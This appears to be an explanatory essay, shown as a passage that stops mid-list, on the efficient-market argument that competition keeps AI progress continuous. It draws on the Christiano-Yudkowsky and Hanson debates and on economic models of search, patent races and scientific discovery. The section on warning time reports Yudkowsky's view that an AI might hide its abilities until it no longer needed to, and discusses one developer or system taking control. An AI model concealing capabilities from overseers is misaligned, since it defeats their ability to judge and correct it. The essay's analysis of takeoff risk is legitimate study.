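# Competition, investment and the efficient-market argument for continuous AI progress

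## What does the argument claim?

The efficient-market argument for continuous AI progress holds that when many well-funded organisations chase the same valuable improvements, someone finds each one early, while it is still small, so no single AI developer makes a sudden large jump past the others. The name comes from finance, where an efficient market is one whose prices already reflect available information, so no one can reliably profit from it. In the AI version, overlooked research ideas take the place of mispriced shares. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the argument its best-known form, and the economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by studying innovation. The argument's most persistent critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects advanced AI to arrive abruptly and with disastrous results.

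Christiano thinks the valuable parts of AI research are like blackberries along a busy footpath. Everyone who passes can see them, so people pick each berry on the day it ripens or a little before, and nobody goes home with a full bucket. Yudkowsky thinks the part that matters most may well be like blackberries on a lane no one uses, which hang there until somebody wanders in and fills a bucket in ten minutes.

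The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The frontier is the best performance anyone has reached at a given time, and a developer's lead is the time a rival needs to match what that developer can do now. The argument is only about the frontier. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano granted that individual projects often leap forward, such as when a team learns a training trick that others already use. He thought such leaps were rare at the frontier because the teams there have already taken the easy gains, meaning improvements that take little money or effort.

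The usual definition of a sudden jump, or discontinuity, comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by AI Impacts, the research group Katja Grace co-founded. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual work.) A discontinuity is an advance that moves a measure far above its past trend, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. If chess programs have gained 50 rating points a year and one new program adds 250, the discontinuity is five years. AI Impacts gives the example of a 2007 jump in computer chess equal to a bit over five years of progress.

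Drawing the past trend takes judgement, and the choice of measure matters at least as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal prints a paper about it in the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, and society changes completely in the year it rises from 66 to 200. A graph of the AI's effect on the world would show an enormous discontinuity even though the graph of its IQ has none.

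### Speed, step size and lead

People often treat three different predictions as one: that AI will progress fast, that it will progress in large steps, and that one developer will get far ahead.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, and notes that people often confuse the two. A takeoff could last a few months and still consist of hundreds of small advances. Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, by which he means that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano adds that slow takeoff brings large effects sooner, since weaker systems would already be changing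 the economy. Yudkowsky objected that these effects come sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and may well come at a later date.

The size of the steps in AI progress also doesn't determine how far one developer leads the others. A laboratory could make a huge advance, publish it and see every rival copy it within weeks, leaving it with almost no lead. A company can also stay ahead for years by small steps, and Yudkowsky gave the chipmaker TSMC as an example of a firm with such an advantage despite rivals who invest billions. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* says that someone could take over the world "without a step change in anything", but that a takeover is less likely without one. Evidence that AI improves in small steps therefore doesn't prove that several developers will stay level.

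### The debate from 2008 to 2021

Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued the matter at length in late 2008 on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself explosively. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another so quickly that it keeps them private until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that, besides a few key insights, a good tool needs "thousands of small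 insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson then listed the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. More competitors shrink the gap between best and second best, as do information leaks, which let rivals copy the leader. Designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. Hanson calls such progress "lumpy", and for one AI team to jump far ahead, AI would have to be much lumpier than other fields. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser 2016) reproduces Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with tiny resources finds one big innovation in AI software and grows from there. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added the speed with which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He argued that an AI that improves the process that improves it would either stall or explode.

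Yudkowsky and Hanson did not persuade each other. DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero without any human knowledge of Go, and it played better as a result, which Yudkowsky took as strong evidence for his side. Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, that one big advance is like one big earthquake, which should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two big advances in a row would count for more.

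By February 2018, the main statement of the case for continuity was Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). It argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the slightly worse version first. It also argued that AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent system would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military capability. Christiano conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception in the historical record. Astral Codex Ten reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

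In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a commentary on that essay, and he and Christiano then argued about it in a chat channel over several days. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a forerunner with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. His favourite example was the chimpanzee, which shares most of its brain design with humans but builds nothing comparable to a nuclear plant. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas companies will be trying to make AI useful at every stage.

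In a discussion of the Wright brothers, Christiano gave two beliefs that underlie his position. One is that valuable things usually take a lot of work, which he regards as a strong empirical fact about technology. The other is that larger returns draw more people, which he called "a slightly-less-strong fact about sociology". He said that they combine disjunctively, so either is enough on its own. If a great advance needs years of labour by many people, no small team can produce it suddenly. If it takes little work, its value should already have attracted many people to it. The more people have searched an area, the surer he is that doing much better there will take a great deal of work, and he thinks this regularity is extremely strong in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors.

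Yudkowsky agreed that things often take a lot of work but replied that the conclusion needs further premises. He said that some advances take 20 or 200 people, and that core research groups often scale badly beyond 50. He argued that Christiano's conclusion also requires that AGI costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit.

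### Four assumptions

Written out in full, the argument rests on four assumptions:

1. The gains are visible in advance.
2. Many funded actors pursue them independently.
3. Partial versions are possible and worth having.
4. Rivals can catch up quickly.

Each of them closes a different route to a large jump or a large lead.

If the gains are not visible, a whole industry can spend heavily on work close to the important idea while one small team finds it. The entire improvement then arrives at once, because nobody had achieved any part of it earlier. Yudkowsky described this in terms of "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's word for important things that someone could know but few people do. He said Christiano's view rules out any secret that would let one group spend $1 billion on the key path before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Rob Bensinger, who joined the exchange on Yudkowsky's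 side, added that undiscovered facts of physics can surprise even a perfectly efficient market. The researcher Steven Byrnes makes this point today because he expects the decisive AI to be of a different kind from current systems.

Gains can also remain when people see them but few have the money or inclination to pursue them. The standard example from AI is AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero. Christiano attributes its sudden strength to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had been setting the record, and Yudkowsky likewise noted that no other medium-sized team with a corporation's computers was trying to build such a system. Easy gains had accumulated because nobody was pursuing them. Having many competitors doesn't guarantee that such gains will be found, either. If fifty laboratories all follow the same plan, they leave the same approaches untried, and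 one that departs from the plan may find as much there as if it had no competitors.

Competition can divide an advance into small steps only if partial versions of it exist. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the first nuclear reactor. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that split, on average, *k* further atoms, so after *n* rounds the reaction has changed by a factor of *k* to the power *n*. With *k* at 0.999, ten thousand rounds shrink the reaction to about one 22,000th of its starting size. With *k* at 1.001, they multiply it by about 22,000. The two reactors are built almost identically, but the weaker one is useless as a source of power. If some ability in AI has a threshold like this, a thousand competitors could approach it by tiny improvements and the effect would still come all at once. Partial versions must also be worth something, because the money for each small step is supposed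 to come from people who want the previous one. Christiano expects developers to sell weaker systems on the way to stronger ones.

Small steps keep developers level only if rivals can catch up quickly. If a front-runner improves its system by 2% a week while its rivals, without access to its methods, manage 1%, no single week shows a jump, but after a year its system is about 1.67 times as good as theirs. At their own pace, the rivals would need almost another year to reach that level. Hanson expects rivals to keep up because he thinks knowledge leaks. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he describes powerful techniques that stay secret within one project for a long time as "quite rare". An AI that does its developer's research could seriously weaken this assumption, because the company would use each gain to make further gains before anyone outside saw them.

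### Warning time and control

Whether the argument is right affects how much warning the world gets before dangerous AI arrives. If AI advances in small steps, systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones will already be in use, so researchers can test them and governments can see what is coming. Astral Codex Ten describes a sudden jump in which transformative AI may arrive while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away, and safety methods would have to work the first time, without trial and error. Hanson also links the pace of progress to warning in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he judges AI unlikely to be lumpy enough to come without much warning.

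It also affects who ends up in charge. A developer with a large enough lead could determine the outcome more or less alone, for good or ill. If many developers stay close together, the outcome depends on markets, states and bargaining, and nobody controls it. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that if there is only one main AI system, designing it so that its values will not drift might be enough to prevent drift. With many systems of similar ability, he argues, preventing drift also takes strong global governance, which he thinks will be hard to achieve any time soon.

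Yudkowsky doubts that the warning would do much good. In 2021 he pointed to Covid, a visible danger to which regulators still responded slowly, and noted that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had their own vaccines. He also thought an AI might conceal its abilities until it no longer needed to. He was willing to discuss a world in which AGI comes as the sum of many small innovations from many competing investors, but he said he expected everyone to die in that world too.

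## Do more searchers make discoveries smaller?

Christiano holds that the more people have searched an area, the more work it takes to do much better there. In a standard economic model of search, researchers draw ideas from a distribution, and a new idea is useful only if it beats the best one so far. Economists built such models to explain growth and patents, but the models also apply to step size, which is how much one discovery raises the frontier. In the simplest version, adding searchers makes discoveries come sooner and leaves their average size unchanged.

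### Only the best idea counts

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagined a company that could try two research projects for making the same product and would use at most one of the results. Project alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal odds. Project omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 one time in five and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega 19.7. The company should still try omega first, because it can fall back on alpha if omega fails. Someone who keeps only the best result loses little from a bad one, and Weitzman concluded that unlikely projects with high payoffs are prime candidates to investigate early.

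This suggests that a well-run industry tries its long shots early. In the example, though, starting with omega is worth only slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 versus 55.9). If the interest rate is 11%, the company does better to start with alpha, and it then never tries omega, whatever alpha delivers.

Weitzman's company knows the odds of each project in advance. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) uses a simpler set-up, in which all ideas come from one distribution in random order. The second idea beats the first with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and the hundredth beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/100. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records, or ideas that beat all earlier ones. After N ideas it is about ln N + 0.58, where ln is the natural logarithm. That makes 5.2 records in the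 first hundred ideas and 7.5 in the first thousand, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives the example of daily temperatures in Palo Alto. If they have no trend, the chance that the Kth day sets a record is 1/K.

The size of a record depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose the value of ideas follows an exponential distribution with mean s, in which the chance that an idea is better than x falls by the same proportion with every extra unit of x. An idea that beats the current best does so by s on average, however good the current best is. The first idea is also worth s on average, and the best of N ideas is worth about s(ln N + 0.58), which is 5.2s after 100 ideas and 7.5s after 1,000. The last 900 ideas yield only about 2.3 records, but each is as large, on average, as the first. About one record in twenty is larger than 3s, and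 more searchers make records arrive sooner without changing those odds.

### Thicker tails and ceilings

The tail of the distribution determines whether steps grow or shrink as the search goes on. It describes how quickly very good ideas become rare. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea is better than x is x^−β, which falls much more slowly than in the exponential case.

| Distribution of ideas | Best of 100 draws | Best of 1,000 draws | Average gain from a new record |
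|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and a ceiling of 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | Half the remaining distance to the ceiling |
| Normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ | 2.5σ | 3.2σ | About 0.3σ, slowly shrinking |
| Exponential, with mean s | 5.2s | 7.5s | s |
| Pareto, with β = 2 and a minimum of 1 | 18 | 56 | As much again as the old record |

The argument for continuity is strong if the distribution has a ceiling, because each step has less room than the one before, and weak if the distribution is normal. Under a Pareto distribution, the steps grow in proportion to the frontier. When the shape parameter β is 2, one record in a hundred multiplies the frontier by ten or more, whereas when β is 10, only about one in a thousand even doubles it. Kortum reports that econometric estimates of 1/β are generally below 0.1. At 0.1, the average record raises the frontier by about 11%.

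Kortum chose the Pareto distribution because it lets a constant number of records a year produce steady percentage growth, and American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985. With a thinner tail, new ideas are small and their number has to keep rising to sustain that growth. In 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, 186,000 of them of American origin. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents rose more than twentyfold over about a century. Jones later concluded that the thin-tailed model fits better and that the typical new idea is only slightly better than the last. This is evidence for small steps, although changes in patent law may explain part of the rise, and AI research could have a different tail from the whole economy, which these patents cover.

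### Steps measured in years

AI Impacts expresses a step in years of progress, which requires knowing how often records come. If K is the number of ideas tried so far, each new idea has about a 1/K chance of setting a record. The number of records per year is then the number of new ideas per year divided by K, which is the growth rate of cumulative effort.

Suppose cumulative effort grows 2.5-fold a year. The continuous growth rate is ln 2.5, or 0.92, so a record comes about every 1.1 years. In the exponential case, an average record adds s to the frontier, which rises by 0.92s a year, so one average record equals about 1.1 years of progress. The same holds in the Pareto case if progress is measured in percentages, and in the case with a ceiling if progress is measured by the percentage fall in the remaining distance.

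This result depends on how fast cumulative effort grows, not on the number of searchers. In a field whose cumulative effort grows 4% a year, an average record equals about 25 years of progress, even if the field employs a million people. Suppose the field growing 2.5-fold a year doubles its workforce and then grows at its old rate. Records come twice as often at first, but after a year they come only 25% more often than before, and the difference keeps shrinking. If annual effort stops growing, records become rarer and each one equals more years of progress.

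Jones's own model supports the argument for continuity much better. In it, ideas are recipes that combine ingredients, and N ingredients make 2 to the power N possible recipes. Each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, which brings 0.69 new records on average, however many recipes people have already tried. If ten researchers add one ingredient each per year, they set about seven records a year, and twenty researchers set about fourteen. The frontier also rises twice as fast with twenty researchers, so each record equals half as many years of progress. In this model, more searchers make steps permanently smaller.

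That result requires researchers to sift an exploding number of combinations. The economist George Akerlof is said to have objected that most combinations are "like chicken ice cream". Jones replies that people can discard the bad ones quickly, as chess grandmasters do with bad lines of play. How well AI researchers can do this matters a great deal. If each test of a new training method takes an expensive experiment, the number of draws is closer to the number of experiments than to the number of conceivable combinations.

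Both models also leave out some things that make progress less even. Kortum holds the distribution of undiscovered ideas fixed, but says a natural extension would let a success shift it. A discovery that opens a new approach would then start a new count of attempts. The first ten attempts at an approach produce about three records within it, as many as the next 190, so a burst of quick gains could follow if the new approach can already compete with the old one. The models also assume that draws are independent. If AI developers copy one another's choices of what to try, a thousand attempts may amount to only a few dozen independent draws.

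### Many things to improve

An AI system's performance depends on its training data, its learning algorithm, its chips, the software that keeps the chips busy and many other things that people can improve separately. Suppose there are 20 such components with equal weight, that people search for improvements to each one independently, and that effort on each grows 2.5-fold a year. Together the components produce about 18 records a year, so an average record equals about 20 days of progress, compared with 1.1 years if there were only one component. A record would have to be 18 times the average size to equal a full year of progress, and the odds against that are about 90 million to one.

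In this model, one company improving 20 separate things progresses more smoothly than 20 companies trying to improve the same thing. Rivals help mainly by increasing the number of ideas tried. Kortum gets smooth productivity growth for a whole economy in the same way, because uneven steps in individual products average out across very many products.

This averaging could plausibly fail in AI in several ways. If one component accounts for half the total, an average record in it equals six and a half months of progress. If one discovery improves all 20 components at once, as a better general training method might, it acts like a record in a field with only one component, where the average is 1.1 years of progress. Sometimes the weakest component limits the whole, so gains in the others stay hidden until someone improves it, and then they all appear together.

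Thick tails also weaken the smoothing effect of averaging. Suppose a total is the sum of 20 components, each drawn from a Pareto distribution with β = 2. With the same growth in effort, each component improves by about 58% a year, and about once every five and a half years a record multiplies one of them by ten or more. If the components were equal before that record, it raises the total by at least 45%, or about ten months of progress. This jump is still smaller than the average record in a single-component field.

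### How soon does a rival get there?

The same models give an estimate of a developer's lead. Suppose first that rivals look for different ideas that serve the same purpose and keep their results secret. With an exponential tail, more competitors shrink the leader's margin, as Hanson argues, but only up to a limit. Jones notes that the gap between the best idea and the second-best averages s however many ideas there are. If each of M rivals has tried equally many ideas, the leader's average margin over the runner-up is s × M × ln(M/(M−1)). That is 1.39s with two rivals, 1.12s with five and 1.03s with twenty. Most of the reduction comes from the first few competitors, and the average margin stays above s however many there are.

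Models of patent races cover the other case, in which everyone wants the same invention. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays at the start for a chance to invent something, the date of its success is random, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. In Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980), firms instead pay as they go until one of them wins. With this change, each firm spends more on research as the number of rivals grows, whereas in Loury's model it spends less. In both models, a firm that is still searching has a constant chance of success per unit of time, written h.

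Once the first of M rivals has found the idea, M−1 are still looking. If each keeps the same success rate h and learns nothing from the winner, their combined success rate is (M−1)h, so the expected wait for the second discovery is 1/((M−1)h). If h is 0.5 a year, a firm working alone would need two years on average. The expected gap between the first and second discoveries is then two years with two rivals, six months with five, and about five weeks with twenty. With five rivals, about one gap in seven is longer than a year.

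In this formula, M counts only the rivals searching for that particular idea. In an industry of twenty companies, the expected gap is two years if only two are working on the idea, and if only one is, the formula gives no second discovery. The gap is also longer for harder ideas. With h at 0.02, the average gap is more than two and a half years even with twenty rivals.

The constant chance of success is the least realistic assumption. Doraszelski (2003) points out that it makes what a firm learned from past research irrelevant to its current research, so a team that has worked on a problem for five years is no nearer the answer than one that started today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes what happens when past work counts. A follower whose chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's will not compete unless it can jump ahead. Some rivals therefore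 drop out, and M falls when the leader has built up an advantage.

Copying has the opposite effect. A rival can catch up faster than the formula implies by seeing the product, hiring someone who built it or merely learning that it is possible, and AI laboratories can do all three.

### How crowded is science?

The worked figures above depend on how many people are pursuing the same idea, and sociologists have long collected cases in which several people found the same one. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 and proposed in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought the discoveries that needed explaining were those made by only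 one person.

Merton claimed less from these cases than the slogan suggests. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he says that discoveries become inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. So nobody can supply the number the race formula needs, which is how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

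*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested Merton's idea on a large scale. It used citations to identify multiple discoveries, counting influential papers as the same discovery if they had displaced the same earlier paper, so that later authors cited the new paper and not the old one. If every discovery had the same modest chance of extra finders, the number of finders would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups almost never occur. Instead, the distribution had a long tail, with a few discoveries having very many finders, which means that attention is very uneven. The same pattern appeared in Merton's list, a list of 1,434 cases and data on proteins.

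They also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable, which is harder to accept because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery or being independent. One of their examples is the structure of DNA. Franklin and Gosling's paper and Watson and Crick's both displaced an earlier proposal, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. The citation measure is also fragile, since one missing citation can move it from one end of its scale to the other, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025).

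Lists of famous cases can't show how common multiple discovery is, since nobody lists the discoveries that had one finder. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that try to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, from which Clancy estimates a risk of about 2.5% per project. Among protein structures the rate is 2.9%. The rate for US patents is far lower, with disputes over who invented something first arising for about 0.02% of successful applications.

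Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If the risk that someone else publishes it stays constant at 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is between 54% and 67%. In the race formula, this means all rivals together have a rate of only 0.02 to 0.03 a year, so the expected gap between first and second is 33 to 50 years. The example with twenty rivals and a five-week gap has a combined rate of 9.5 a year, hundreds of times higher than in ordinary science.

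The protein data are the best available, because structural biologists must deposit a finished structure in a shared database before they publish. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before any of them could see the others' work. They found 1,611 such races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. Since deposits usually stay hidden for two to six months, this count includes only teams that finished at nearly the same time and misses any that were a year behind.

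Scientists expect far more competition than they face. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average guess was 25%, but the measured rate was about 3%. The loser also does better than in Loury's model, where second place earns nothing. The second paper gets 44% of the two papers' combined citations, so a scientist who expects to come second still has a reason to continue.

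All these rates are for typical ideas, and important ones attract more people. In Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, the protein projects with the most scientific potential draw the most entrants, and the model predicts that their teams rush the most and do the poorest work. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the risk of being beaten to an important idea is 10% a year, the chance that nobody else finds it in 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that science has plenty of backup for ideas whose importance is clear in advance, but little for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. The efficient-market argument is well supported for the first kind of idea, and the second kind is what Yudkowsky means by a secret.

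Wars and political barriers have sometimes cut scientists off from one another, which offers another check. During the First World War, papers from the two sides grew steadily less similar in topic, but they would have stayed similar if multiple discoveries were very common. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields in which Americans did little. One problem had stumped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis for 20 years, and no American he asked could help. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the total output of American mathematicians, and the citations to it, didn't change much after the Soviet results arrived. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have already crossed the Iron Curtain, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

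## Is research an efficient market?

Clancy's figures suggest that most scientific ideas have only one or two people working on them. If so, research looks quite unlike a stock exchange, where thousands of traders watch the price of every large company. The efficient-market argument assumes that in research, as in the stock market, somebody takes each visible gain almost as soon as it appears. Economists have spent half a century working out when that is true of shares, and some of the conditions they found fit research badly.

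### How prices come to be right

Eugene Fama's 1970 review, *Efficient Capital Markets*, distinguished three versions of the claim that prices reflect available information, which differ in what counts as available. In the weak form, past prices don't help predict future ones. In the semi-strong form, other public information, such as a company's accounts, doesn't help either. In the strong form, even private information gives no advantage. If Φ is the available information, and x is the gap between tomorrow's price and the price traders expected given Φ, efficiency means that x averages zero, or E(x | Φ) = 0.

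Fama and three colleagues tested the semi-strong form on 940 stock splits. Splits usually come with good news about dividends, and the shares rose unusually fast in the months before the split but on average showed no unusual movement afterward. The strong form did worse, because specialists on the New York Stock Exchange could see other people's unfilled orders and made money from them.

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz found a contradiction in the idea of a perfectly efficient market. Information costs money to gather. If prices reflected all of it, nobody would earn anything by gathering it, so nobody would, and prices would then have nothing to reflect. In their solution, prices are always slightly wrong, by just enough to pay the people who correct them. In their model, an uninformed trader, who sees only the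 price, faces more uncertainty about a share than an informed one. The ratio of the two variances settles at e^(2ac), where a is the traders' aversion to risk and c is the cost of the information. If a × c is 0.05, the uninformed trader's variance is about 11% larger than the informed trader's. If a × c is 0.5, it is 2.7 times as large.

Applied to research, this suggests that unclaimed gains should be about as large as the cost of discovering them. A training trick that someone can test in an afternoon won't stay undiscovered for long. An idea that needs a $100 million training run to test could remain untried for years, even in a field full of capable researchers who want it to work.

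Mispricing can also last after experts have noticed it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that this happens because the experts mostly trade with other people's money. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into a share that is worth $100 but sells for $80, and the price then falls to $60. The fund has lost $25 million, and if its clients withdraw the same amount, it has $50 million left. The possible gain on the share has risen from 25% to 67%, but the fund has half as much to invest. A research manager who backs an unfashionable approach is in much the same position. If early results are bad, the project loses staff and budget even if the approach is sound.

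### Matching the parts

| Share market | AI research | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a share | Money and talent going into an approach | Nobody publishes a figure that shows an approach to be overrated or underrated |
| Trader | Laboratory, researcher or investor | A trader can act in seconds, while a laboratory needs months and specialised staff |
| Information about a company | Evidence that an idea will work | Often only an expensive experiment can supply it |
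| Unclaimed profit | Easy gain | Imitators may take much of it |
| Short sale | No counterpart | Sceptics can't profit directly from an overrated approach |

Research has no equivalent of a short sale, and that probably matters more than it seems to. In a short sale, a trader who thinks a share is too expensive borrows it, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. Without such traders, a price can stay wrong even when the error is obvious. In March 2000 the company 3Com sold about 5% of its subsidiary Palm and promised the rest to its own shareholders, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. At the end of the first day Palm traded at $95 and 3Com at $82, so investors were valuing everything else 3Com owned at about minus $60 a share. In *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (2003), Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler attributed the mispricing to the difficulty of borrowing Palm shares to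 sell.

Someone who thinks AI developers are spending too much on one approach would find it even harder to profit from that opinion, because they would have to build the alternative, which may take years and a great deal of capital.

### Efficient markets still jump

Prices can jump even in a perfectly efficient market. Suppose a company has a single drug, and a trial next week will show whether it works. The shares will be worth $100 each if it does and $5 if it doesn't. With a one in ten chance of success, the efficient price today is $14.50. Next week the price will either rise almost sevenfold or fall by about two-thirds. The average surprise is still zero, because a one in ten chance of gaining $85.50 balances a nine in ten chance of losing $9.50. Fama's condition fixes the average of x but doesn't limit how far x can be from it.

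An efficient research field, like an efficient market, can still make sudden leaps. Suppose it costs $50 million to test a new way of training AI, and there is a 1% chance that it produces something worth $5 billion. The test's expected value equals its cost, so an efficient field might well run it. The test would probably fail, but if it succeeded, the field would advance suddenly. An efficient field has no large gains left that people could foresee and cheaply obtain, but it can have any number of large gains that look unlikely until someone achieves them.

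Christiano's rule of thumb assumes more than market efficiency. He told Yudkowsky that he isn't surprised when a successful project returns ten times what it cost, since people pick out the successes, but that a much larger return would surprise him. To rule out the hundredfold return in the example, he also needs his belief that valuable things usually take a lot of work. That is a claim about technology, and no theory of markets can establish it.

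Rob Bensinger made the same point when he remarked that undiscovered physics can surprise even an efficient market. Physics determined that a nuclear bomb would need rare materials, many scientists and a huge engineering project. If physics had allowed one person to build it in a basement, he argued, that would have happened, however many investors were looking elsewhere. He was willing to accept a different argument, from someone with a detailed model of intelligence who could show that today's methods lead to AGI. He could also understand giving Yudkowsky's kind of scenario a 25% chance, but he couldn't follow the step from "machine learning is fairly efficient" to a chance of about 5%.

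Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended that step. If new discoveries in a great many fields almost never have a large immediate impact, he thought it reasonable to conclude that some unidentified common cause makes sudden impact rare, and to expect that cause to operate in AI too. One could instead conclude that every field is different and that the pattern is no guide to AI. Shah's starting estimate was about 5%, and he knew of nothing particular to AI that should move it far.

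Bensinger compared relying on the base rate from past technologies to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it might not have the book you want because most shops don't sell books. He thought the right comparison for AGI was humans, since human intelligence has already taken over the world once, and that steam engines and telescopes were very weak evidence. Shah agreed that a good reason to expect something new should override the base rate, as "totally new physics" would have for someone in 1800 wondering about bombs. But he didn't see why a human brain is a different kind of thing from a neural network.

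Shah's reply is reasonable, but it relies on the historical record and hardly at all on market efficiency. If sudden impact turns out to be common in other fields, his starting estimate is too low, however many companies compete in AI.

### Why inventors leave value unclaimed

Traders who correct a share price keep the profit, but inventors usually don't. Kenneth Arrow explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Arrow concluded that private companies will spend too little on research, especially basic research, because others can use the results for free. A reader of the 2021 exchange argued similarly that an AI researcher may have good reasons for optimism about her approach that she can't quickly convey to investors. So a field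 can push as hard as possible towards a goal while many people in it still know things that others don't.

*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, estimates that an extra dollar of research by American firms returned about 21% to the firm that spent it and about 55% to the economy. The economists followed firms from 1981 to 2001 and measured how close they were in technology, using the kinds of patents they held, and in products, using the industries they sold in. Research by a firm's technological neighbours tends to help it, because ideas spread, while research by its product-market rivals tends to hurt it, because they take its customers. To separate cause from coincidence, the economists used changes in tax credits that made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

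A project that everyone can see is worthwhile may still not get done. If it would return 12% to the company that does it and 40% to society as a whole, but companies need 15% to cover their cost of capital, no company will do it. In AI, this underinvestment could make a jump more likely, because it leaves more easy gains untouched. But it happens because ideas leak, and leaks also shorten the lead of whoever makes the jump. Competition for customers can even lead to too much research, when several companies spend heavily to win the same market. The shortage of research is therefore likely to be worst in work that has no product attached to it.

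Long projects have an additional problem, which Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied using cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before clinical trials begin, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. Trials take longer for early-stage cancers and prevention than for late-stage cancers, where patients die soon enough to show quickly whether a drug delays death. A trial might take three years for metastatic prostate cancer and eighteen for localised prostate cancer.

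Budish and colleagues found that cancers with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had roughly 9% less research. To test whether trial length was responsible, they looked at blood cancers, where regulators have long accepted substitute measures, such as blood counts, that give an answer sooner. The pattern largely disappeared for these cancers. The researchers estimated that American patients diagnosed in a single year lost about 890,000 years of life because of the research shortfall.

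Patents matter less in AI than in medicine, but investors in any field value later returns less. An investor who wants 20% a year values a dollar two years from now at 69 cents, and a dollar ten years from now at 16 cents. A ten-year project therefore has to promise more than four times as much as a two-year project to attract the same investment. If the most capable AI needs a decade of work that earns nothing until the end, profit-seeking investors could rationally decline to fund it.

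### Inadequacy and secrets

Yudkowsky built a general theory of such failures in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). It depends on keeping apart three properties that people tend to run together:

- **Efficient.** Nobody can predict the price better than the market does. Yudkowsky's example is Microsoft's share price.
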